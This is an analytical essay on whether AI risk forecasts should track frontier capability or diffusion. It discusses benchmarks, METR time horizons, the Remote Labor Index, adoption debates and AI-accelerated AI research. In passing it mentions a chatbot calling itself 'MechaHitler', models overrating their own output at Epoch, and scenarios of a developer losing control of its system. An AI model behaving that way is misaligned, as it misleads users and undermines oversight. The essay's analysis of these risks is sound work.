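# Should AI risk forecasts track frontier capability or real-world diffusion?

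## What is the difference between capability, deployment and diffusion?

An AI risk forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence might cause a serious harm, such as mass unemployment, a crippling cyberattack or the loss of human control over AI systems, and of how likely that is. Forecasters can't observe these harms in advance, so they reason from things they can observe. Many track frontier capability, which is what the most capable existing AI systems can do, whether or not their developers have released them. Others track diffusion, which is the spread of a technology through firms, households and public bodies. Deployment comes between the two and means putting a system to use in real work, inside or outside the company that built it. These stages can be years apart, and much of the disagreement about AI timelines arises because people are giving dates for different stages.

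### From a new ability to a changed society

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American policy research organization RAND, divides the path from capability to societal effects into three stages. It covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, but the stages fit narrower abilities too. At "capability existence", a system with the ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that developed it. At "operational deployment", the ability has become part of widely used products or workflows, but society as a whole has changed little. "Societal transformation onset" comes when AI begins to affect productivity, labor markets, national security or geopolitics measurably and at significant scale.

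The middle stage is narrower than deployment in the ordinary sense. A developer can use an unreleased model for its own research long before any product contains it. This internal deployment has real consequences, but it seems to fall under capability existence in the three-stage scheme because nothing widely used has changed.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's risks arise mainly from deployment. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes finer distinctions. It calls the development of new AI methods invention, and the making of usable products from those methods innovation. Adoption is the decision of one person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises, and for a disruptive technology it may require changes to firms, laws and norms. Narayanan's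 slides of the same title divide diffusion into early adoption and a later stage of adaptation, and illustrate the whole sequence with AI that writes software.

The invention in that case is the large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text and computer code. A company might develop the first model that can find and repair a fault in a large program it has never processed before. The company's own engineers can start using it almost at once. Customers can't use it until someone builds the product, a code editor in which the model can read a programmer's files, propose changes and run tests. Then come the early adopters, who in Narayanan's example are individuals making simple apps. At the adaptation stage, people change what they do as well as the tools they use. Narayanan calls this "extreme personalization", which presumably means software made for one person's needs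 instead of for a market. A software firm would adapt by changing who writes code, who checks it and how many people it hires.

Each stage needs its own kind of measurement. Narayanan pairs the model with benchmarks, the product with uplift studies (which compare how professionals do with and without the tool), early adoption with surveys, and adaptation with economic indicators. These measures can give conflicting results for the same tool. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 randomized trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced open-source developers worked 19 percent slower with frontier coding tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. The tools in that trial are long out of date, so the result doesn't show what current ones do, but it is a good reason not to infer a product's effect from its users' opinion of it.

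Deployment and diffusion can also affect capability, because developers learn from use what needs fixing. They learn slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. For self-driving cars, this process took more than two decades, as the Knight First Amendment Institute essay recounts. Sarma and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that sufficiently capable systems could speed up their own deployment and shorten the gaps between stages. The gaps for earlier technologies are therefore evidence about how long AI's will be, but they don't determine it.

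### Breadth of use and depth of use

Diffusion is a matter of degree, unlike deployment, which happens on a particular date. A diffusion forecast therefore means little unless the forecaster specifies a level, such as use by half of all firms or in a tenth of all working hours. The diffusion lag is the time between when a capability first exists and when it reaches a stated level of use or effect. The same technology can have a short lag to one level and a very long lag to another.

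Breadth of use is often confused with depth of use. Breadth is the share of people or firms that use AI at all, and depth is the share of work or working hours in which they use it. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute cites a study that measured both in the United States. In August 2024, 40 percent of adults used generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Most of them used it infrequently, so it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours, and the corresponding rise in labor productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

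In those last two ranges, each productivity figure is a quarter of the matching share of hours, as it would be if an hour of work with AI yielded about 25 percent more than an hour without it. The effect on output is then the share of hours multiplied by the gain per hour. The number of users is not part of this calculation, so a million new users who open the tool once a month barely change the result. The figures are more than two years old and do not show the level of use today.

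Whether one technology spread faster than another can depend on whether we measure how many people use it or how much they use it. Generative AI reached 40 percent of American adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while the personal computer reached 20 percent within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this comparison ignores hours of use, and that a PC was expensive whereas trying a chatbot costs little or nothing. They think generative AI may well have spread more slowly when measured by intensity of use. Sarma and colleagues describe a similar dispute over ChatGPT, which had 100 million users within two months of its launch. People who expect slow diffusion respond that the right measure is deep integration into the economy, not sign-ups.

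Depth can also increase much faster than breadth. If a single AI company handed nearly all of its programming to its own models, depth of use there would approach its maximum, but a national survey of adoption would not show the change.

### Benchmarks and time horizons

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets evaluators compare AI systems with one another and sometimes with people. Benchmarks become less useful over time. On MMLU, a 2020 test of knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent scored by human experts. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent by 2023, and that later models scored so close together near the top that the test was hardly useful for comparing them. Test questions also leak into training data and inflate the scores.

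METR's time horizon is a way of putting many tasks on one scale, with human working time as the unit. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out the procedure. METR runs each model about eight times on each task and has people do the tasks against the clock. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time $t$:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b\ln t)}}$$

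The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses one half, so $t_{50} = e^{a/b}$. Requiring a higher success rate gives a shorter horizon. The 80 percent horizon is $t_{50} \times 4^{-1/b}$, which is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon when the slope $b$ is 1.

A horizon of five hours means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person five hours. It does not mean that the model can work alone for five hours; METR (2026) notes that models usually finish such tasks much faster than people do. The human times are rough. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they probably overstate how long an expert would need, because the testers know less about the task than a professional who does similar work every day.

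METR's time horizon estimates have wide error bars. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For its successor, Opus 4.6, the estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the noise to a shortage of very long tasks and to a test suite that the newest models had nearly exhausted. The overall trend is more certain than the individual estimates. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On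 the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found the jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

In December 2026, frontier models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). They are weaker on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). The underlying evaluations cover public models (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*), so they would miss a stronger system that a developer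 has kept private, although that system is also part of frontier capability.

### The thing forecast and the thing watched

The target of a forecast is the event or change it predicts, such as a number of deaths, a jump in economic growth or a fall in employment. An indicator is anything the forecaster tracks to estimate when the target will occur, such as benchmark scores or adoption rates. Much of the dispute over capability and diffusion is confused because one side defends an indicator while the other attacks a target.

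GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent of candidates on the American bar exam, but that score is a poor basis for forecasts about lawyers. The exam relies heavily on recalled knowledge, which language models are good at, and much less on the harder-to-measure skills of legal practice. This is a problem of construct validity, or how far a test measures what people take it to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor find the same weakness in forecasting questions, which tend to be narrow because their outcomes must be indisputable. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives the example of a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus about "human-machine intelligence parity". Forecasters gave parity a 95 percent chance by 2040, but the question's terms concern only exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science.

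*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on AI's use inside those companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight, since Naam converted the benchmark side from a different capability index, but a gap of that size still matters to anyone who treats the METR curve as a direct measure of how much research AI can do. Participants in a discussion written up by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) similarly said that benchmark-based definitions of AI are poorly suited to assessing strategic risk. They wanted forecasters to look at more relevant capabilities, rather than at adoption data, and gave as examples automating large parts of research and development and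 operating autonomously over long periods.

Adoption rates also have a validity problem. Depth of use is a sensible measure for forecasting total output, but breadth of use is a poor one. They may both be of little use for forecasting the danger that a small group does something terrible with a powerful model. Some outcomes also depend on a step that no measure of AI captures. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. The number of promising molecules would then rise steeply long before any patient benefited.

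### Two dates that do not conflict

Sarma and colleagues imagine an AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045. Both may be right, because the researcher is predicting when a capability will exist and the economist is predicting when it will change society. If both are right, the diffusion lag is about fifteen years. We could see whether they disagree only if each gave both dates. The researcher might expect mass automation by 2032, or the economist might think AGI is decades away. A similar gap can appear within a single group of respondents. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

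Sorting forecasts by stage leaves some disputes unresolved. As the RAND review acknowledges, people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often still reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. The date to plan by also depends on the kind of harm. Sarma and colleagues advise that safety and security measures should be based on capability, because a dangerous capability can have consequences before it is widely used, while labor and education policy can follow economic effects as they appear. The 2030 date matters for harm that a single company or attacker could cause with the new system, and the 2045 date for harm that would occur only once employers across the economy had replaced their staff.

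Many harms are harder to place than these. Some may require a few thousand users, deep use in one industry, access to a laboratory, or a public body that relies on the system and cannot easily stop using it. To estimate when any of these harms could occur, a forecaster first has to identify the conditions it requires.

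## Why might risk follow deployment rather than capability?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system can cause harm only after somebody deploys it, so how people use AI deserves more attention than how fast it improves. They call AI a "normal" technology, a class in which they include electricity and the internet. They expect it to change society as those technologies did, through the decisions of people and institutions, with the largest changes taking decades.

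### From capability to policy, premise by premise

The essay's first premise is that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy a system. A model that can design a drug doesn't cure anyone while it sits unused on its developer's servers. Similarly, a model's errors in assessing criminals cause no injustice until a court relies on them. We therefore can't predict when the effects will arrive directly from how fast developers improve their methods.

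The next premise is that every stage between a new method and a changed society has its own speed limit. Invention is slowed because researchers crowd around popular ideas. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the field neglected neural networks, the basis of today's AI, for decades. Product development is limited by how slowly developers learn from real use, which held back self-driving cars. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published debate, Cotra and Narayanan discuss another cause of delay, that few people want to be test subjects for an unfinished product.

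According to the essay, adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. Its authors had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had seemed accurate in its maker's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Failures like that give hospitals and regulators good reason to move slowly.

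The remaining premise concerns limits outside the AI system. Somebody has to give a drug to people and wait to learn whether it is safe, and a government has to try an economic policy to learn whether it works. A better model might propose better drugs and policies, but it can't shorten the wait by improving its own design, and society may refuse to let it experiment faster. Some outside limits are just institutional failures. American air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology at great cost, although better technology exists.

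If this is right, governments have many chances to intervene between the creation of a capability and any harm it causes, and they should concentrate on deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from unforeseen harms. They oppose drastic measures to restrict AI development, which they think would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

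The premises support that conclusion only if "deployment" means the same thing throughout, but its meaning seems to change between premises. If any use of a model counts, including use by a single criminal or the developer's own staff, then harm follows deployment nearly by definition. But most of the speed limits no longer apply, because procurement rules and staff training don't slow down a lone criminal. If deployment means wide use by established institutions, the speed limits do apply, but some harms can happen before deployment.

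*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) distinguishes deployment from diffusion, because a developer can almost immediately add a new capability to a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, long before most of them use it for anything important. A harm that requires only deployment could therefore arrive almost immediately too.

The guide also separates their economic claim from their safety claim. The economic claim is that better models won't remove the barriers to diffusion. The safety claim is mainly that people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the right goals. They acknowledge that a reader can accept one claim and reject the other. So a forecaster can't apply their decades-long timeline for economic change to the risk of losing control of an AI system, which depends on whether the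 safety claim is right.

### What changed by November 2026

The guide appeared in September 2025, soon after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people and new readers had turned to the original essay as a result. Narayanan and Kapoor thought these readers had misunderstood it. They expected slow effects even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough would show whether they were right. They now described the core of their thesis as a causal framework, almost a tautology, rather than a particular forecast, although the essay had included testable predictions about forecasting and persuasion.

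This makes the thesis harder to refute with benchmark scores. A large social or economic effect soon after a new capability appeared would count against it, and so might recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. The April essay hardly discussed recursive self-improvement, but *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that it wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie outside the systems' design. A footnote concedes that its authors are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

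They also announced plans to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early warning system for capabilities that could transform particular fields. They think such capabilities are necessary for large effects but not always sufficient. So even on their view, a forecaster has to watch capability to know when the slower stages can begin.

In November 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and fellow computer scientist Rishi Bommasani launched a nonprofit research group, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). Kapoor and colleagues set out four theses for it. The first two are that advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology, and that human and organizational change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities will. The other two are that institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform, and that alignment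 is only one of many defenses, of which resilience is the most neglected and should become central.

Much of this was in the 2025 essay, but the emphasis has shifted. None of the four theses repeats the estimate of decades. The founders expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and the first item on their research agenda is measuring progress toward recursive self-improvement, starting with tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research. They also criticize people who treat bottlenecks as a reason to leave institutions alone. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for example, the founders want to know whether computer simulation or different rules could make trials faster. This research program is sensible, but the more bottlenecks STABL removes, the less forecasters can rely on past delays to predict how quickly AI will spread.

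### Do benchmarks overstate what AI can do?

One argument for tracking deployment is that test scores overstate how useful AI is. Researchers can check this by giving models jobs that people have been paid to do.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents such a test, built for the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. Most of the material is past work bought from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The index's 240 projects cover fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and the input files, and three human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which a majority of the evaluators judge that the agent's work is at least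 as good as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed six of 240 projects, an automation rate of 2.5 percent. The next two each completed five, so the ranking meant little. Evaluators found poor quality in 46 percent of the agents' work and missing parts in 36 percent. Some videos ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. By then, fewer and fewer questions on knowledge tests were hard for leading models. The contrast between those test results and the agents' work was strong evidence that such tests are a poor guide to performance on whole jobs.

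The best score rose more than sixteenfold over the next thirteen months. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 15.8 percent, compared with about 4 percent for the previous leader. In November, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent, or about 99 of the 240 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 percent.

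Better models were only part of the reason. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticized the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the second approved or the money ran out. Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "innovation" for this step from a model to a usable product, which took months here.

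These results weaken the claim that ability on real jobs lags far behind ability on tests, but they don't refute it. Fable 5.2 still fails on most projects. The index also leaves out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team, which is a large part of most jobs. But a draft that a professional could finish in an hour counts as a failure, so the automation rate understates how much AI can help someone who stays involved.

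Two other findings from July support the complaint about benchmarks more directly. The Center for AI Safety found that the models' success rates did not fall as the time a person would need for the job rose. The models could not transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly, but they finished some coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours. METR's time horizon is based on the assumption that longer tasks are harder, so it's a poor guide to which freelance jobs AI will take over. The Center also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge calibrated on older models. The judge gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9 percent, while human evaluators gave it 6.25 percent. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a benchmark with an automated grader can show which model is ahead while greatly exaggerating how good it is.

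A trial at the research group Epoch AI shows that even the order in which benchmarks rank models can mislead. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports on six models that attempted tasks from the staff's jobs. None met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task. When the staff graded the results by hand, Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie at the top of Epoch's benchmark index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

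The trial is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor on this point, even though one research group with high standards is a small sample and two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. Anyone who used the index to choose between the two leading models would have missed a 17-point gap in how well they did the work.

A success rate that looks high on a test may also be too low for work that nobody checks. If an office process had twenty steps, each with an independent 97 percent chance of success, the whole process would succeed only about 54 percent of the time. That is a strong reason for a bank or hospital to adopt AI slowly. Reliability matters much less to an attacker who can retry easily and needs to succeed only once. With a 40 percent chance per attempt, at least one of three independent attempts will succeed 78 percent of the time. Unreliability therefore delays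 ordinary commercial use more than it delays some kinds of misuse.

### Why one slow step holds back the rest

Suppose AI speeds up part of a job and leaves the rest alone. Let $f$ be the share of the original working time that AI affects, and $s$ the number of times faster that part becomes. The unaffected part still takes $1-f$ of the original time and the rest now takes $f/s$, so the job as a whole speeds up by

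$$\text{total speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a program gains from extra processors, also applies when AI speeds up only part of a job. If AI does 80 percent of a job ten times faster, the job takes $0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28$ of the original time, so it goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if that 80 percent took no time, the job would go only five times faster.

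| Share of the job affected | That part 10 times faster | That part 100 times faster | That part instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

If an AI does 80 percent of a job ten times faster, the whole job gets done 3.6 times faster. Making the AI another ten times faster on those tasks raises the overall speedup only to 4.8, while extending the original tenfold speedup to 95 percent of the job raises it to 6.9. Forecasts that extrapolate from a model's performance on the tasks it already does well will therefore tend to overestimate its effect on the whole job.

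In February 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI was writing 90 percent of the lines of code at the company, but estimated that coding models sped up its work overall by only 15 to 20 percent. By the formula, the company would get a 20 percent gain if a sixth of its work became instantaneous. The figures are ten months old, but they show why the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of its effect.

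Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier waves of computing had already made efficient, rather than the slow parts. Time spent checking the AI's output can also reduce the gain. If people spend a tenth of the original working time on it, the speedup in the 80 percent example falls from 3.6 to 2.6. This review is hard to skip when models rate their own work too highly, as they did at Epoch.

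The formula describes one job with fixed steps, but people can rearrange them. A drug company with a cheap supply of excellent candidates could run more trials at once, or waste fewer on drugs that were going to fail. Each trial would take as long as before, but the trials would yield more cures. The formula also doesn't explain why AI leaves part of a job untouched. A law may require a person to do that part, or the model may be unable to do it. Better models would change only the second situation, and the main objections to Narayanan and Kapoor depend on which situation is more common.

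### Do the boldest users set the pace?

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to the essay in 2025 on behalf of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research automates itself within a few years. His reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will determine the speed of adoption.

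Alexander's main example is the sepsis tool. A hospital had to buy it, connect it to its computer systems and train its doctors, so the whole institution had to agree. A doctor can start using a chatbot without any of that. Alexander, who is a doctor, cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and reports that colleagues often type in a treatment plan and ask what they have missed. Because a language model is general and easy to talk to, people can fit it into their work as they would a junior colleague, sometimes against their employer's rules. On this view, AI gets past the barriers that stopped earlier tools because individuals can adopt it without going through their institution.

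Alexander also rejects hours of use as a measure of importance. In 2025, some journalists suspected that an American official had taken a tariff formula from a chatbot. The government denied it, so the story is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a single session could matter more than thousands of hours of routine use. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to be the decisive users. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use their own models and can start using them at once.

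Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer point by point, but *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* disputes the medical evidence. It cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI but only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent a year earlier. Many of the others used it for tasks such as transcribing notes. Malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage doctors from leaving decisions to AI.

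The two surveys presumably asked different questions, and both are too old to show what doctors do now. Even if Alexander's figure is right, a doctor who consults a chatbot still examines the patient and signs the prescription. Informal use can spread quickly without making a hospital much more productive, because the other steps in treating a patient stay the same. Alexander's objection therefore barely weakens the claim that economic transformation will be slow.

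It is a much stronger objection to the claim that risk in general depends on adoption by slow institutions. If a harm depends on what one AI company or one government office does, the caution of the average hospital is irrelevant. Competition can also displace careful organizations, and safety concerns slow deployment only if someone with the power to stop it cares about them. Alexander mentions the chatbot on the social network X, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update. The company took it down briefly, then restored it, and millions of people kept using it.

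### Is slow adoption a sign of missing capability?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) dismisses the slow-diffusion explanation as "cope", an excuse for models that can't yet do most jobs. He borrows the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's comparison with skilled immigrants, who join a new economy almost immediately, without waiting decades for institutions to adapt. Patel argues that an AI with the same abilities should find this even easier, because it could read a company's entire message archive in minutes, and an employer who had vetted one copy could hire a thousand more without the usual risk of a bad choice.

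Patel thinks the main ability AI models lack is learning on the job. A biologist told him that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel argues that employers don't have to build a training program for each small task when they hire a person, and that most jobs contain hundreds of such tasks, which change from day to day and differ between workplaces.

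Patel also cited the gap between AI companies' revenue and the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn each year. He put it at four orders of magnitude and took it as a measure of how far the models fell short. Revenue is a crude measure of capability, though, because a cheap substitute earns less than the labor it replaces. In the July 2026 tests of the Remote Labor Index, agents had a standard budget of $50 per project, while the professionals had charged an average of $633. Even if AI did all of that work successfully for $50 per project, spending on it would be less than a tenth of the wages it displaced.

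In February 2026 Patel put his argument to Amodei in an interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei agreed that some people use diffusion as an excuse but said the delay is real. His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It is very easy for a developer to set up, but individual programmers and small startups adopt it many months before large companies, because large companies have to get legal and security approval, persuade executives to pay, and roll it out to thousands of developers. Amodei expected AI to spread much faster than any previous technology, "but not infinitely fast". Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025.

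Amodei sells the product, so he has a motive to blame customers' procedures rather than the model, but his spending is more persuasive. He thought that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" might be one to three years away, yet he was unwilling to buy as much computing power as that timeline would justify because, he said, the company could go bankrupt if the revenue arrived even a year later than planned. He would have little reason to worry about such a delay if he privately believed that customers would pay as soon as the capability existed.

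Cases where only one of them varies help separate friction from missing capability. The Claude Code comparison comes close, since startups and large companies can buy the same model. ChatGPT provides another example. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on a given day. Use rose sharply when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. A lack of capability can't have been the earlier obstacle, because the capable models were already available and a product change was enough to get people to use them.

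Other cases favor Patel. He told Amodei that he had spent years trying to build AI tools for his own podcast, for simple tasks such as finding the best clips in a transcript, and that he still hired people. He had no legal department to convince. The models did the work moderately well, but he couldn't teach them to improve as he could an employee. The Remote Labor Index excludes institutional barriers, since the agent receives the brief and the files directly. All of the failures in October 2025 therefore came from limits in capability or in the agent's setup, and most of the gains since then came from improvements in one or the other.

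Both causes are clearly at work, and the disagreement is about how much delay friction adds. Patel told Amodei that he could accept "a slight slowdown". Amodei thought that trillions of dollars in revenue might come a year or two after extremely capable AI, or five years at the very most. Narayanan and Kapoor originally estimated that transformation would take decades. The cases in which the model stays the same show delays of months to about a year, but they involve software that is unusually easy to adopt, so they provide little evidence about hospitals or courts. If Patel is right, slow adoption is evidence of limited capability, and a forecaster who adds a long diffusion lag to a late capability date counts the same weakness twice.

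## Can AI speed up AI research without spreading through the economy?

The delays that Amodei described, such as legal approval and staff training, arise when customers adopt a developer's models. A company that uses its own models to build better ones doesn't have to wait for customers, and the AI Futures Project bases its case on this. If one developer can automate AI research internally, the step that leads to far more capable systems needs hardly any diffusion. A forecaster who relies on adoption data would notice that step late or miss it. This is the strongest argument for following the frontier, and evidence from inside a leading developer has been available to test it since November 2026.

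### How the loop works

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic considers this neither achieved nor inevitable, but AI can start to speed up its own development well before then. Engineers hand parts of their work to a new model, such as writing training code, running experiments and looking for ways to train the next model with less computing power. If that helps, the next model arrives sooner or is more capable, and it can take over more of the work.

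For AI to speed up AI research, only an AI company's own staff have to adopt it. On this view, the usual diffusion lag still applies to AI's effects on the economy, but not to the pace of AI progress. Some dangers, such as a developer losing control of its own system, might also arise before AI spreads through the economy.

How much faster must researchers work before AI improves noticeably faster? Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a rough calculation. Capability depends on "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Because the two are multiplied, their growth rates add:

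$$g_{\text{total}} = g_{\text{algorithms}} + g_{\text{compute}}$$

If the overall rate of progress doubles while computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply the whole increase. Their growth rate must then rise by a factor of $2 + g_{\text{compute}}/g_{\text{algorithms}}$. This factor is 3 if algorithms and computing power used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if algorithms contributed two thirds. Cotra suggests a factor of 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because AI may not have caused the whole acceleration.

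Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of labor and to the square root of experimental computing power. Without more computing power, doubling the pace therefore takes four times as much effective labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which further increases the labor needed. Cotra estimates that AI would now have to speed up researchers' work about tenfold to double overall progress, although the true figure could be much higher or lower.

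A tenfold speedup is equivalent to giving each researcher ten days to work for every day that passes outside the company. This would produce more progress than employing ten times as many researchers, because large teams duplicate work and have to coordinate.

### What would damp it

The square root already acts as a brake, but the model still assumes that enough extra labor can always make up for scarce computing power. That may be false. If the two are hard to substitute for each other, the pace of discovery might instead follow a formula such as

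$$\text{pace} = \frac{2}{1/L + 1/K}$$

where $L$ is research labor and $K$ is experimental computing power, both set to 1 at the start. With $K$ fixed, a tenfold increase in labor raises the pace by a factor of 1.8, compared with 3.2 in Cotra's model, and no amount of labor can more than double it. A developer in this position couldn't double its overall progress through faster researchers alone, because that would require algorithms to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

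The relevant quantity is the elasticity of substitution between labor and computing power, which is 1 in Cotra's model and one half in the formula above. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate it from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The data end in 2024, before AI did much of the research at any of these companies. They can show how developers traded human researchers against computing power, but they include nothing close to a tenfold increase in labor.

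Experiments also take time. The largest training runs take three to four months by outside estimates, and a better-designed run may still take that long. Researchers can learn a lot from small, quick runs, but some problems presumably appear only at full scale.

The need for real-world data could make AI progress depend on diffusion. If developers have to learn from hospitals or factories how their models fail there, the pace of adoption limits how fast they can improve the models at that work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by Kapoor and Narayanan in AI as Normal Technology, adds that some bottlenecks are invisible until progress reaches them. For example, few people recognized the importance of energy for data centers until companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in them.

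AI developers also depend on the wider economy for money. They pay for expensive computing power from sales or from investors who expect sales, which is why Amodei worried about buying too much of it too early. But investors can fund several years of growth in advance, so the need for sales seems too weak a constraint to stop a loop that takes only a year or two.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

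The best evidence on whether the loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about 2.5 full-time METR researchers worked on it between August 12 and October 29. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, staff surveys, and data on training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also showed them forecasts for a future model. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

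METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. Scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9.

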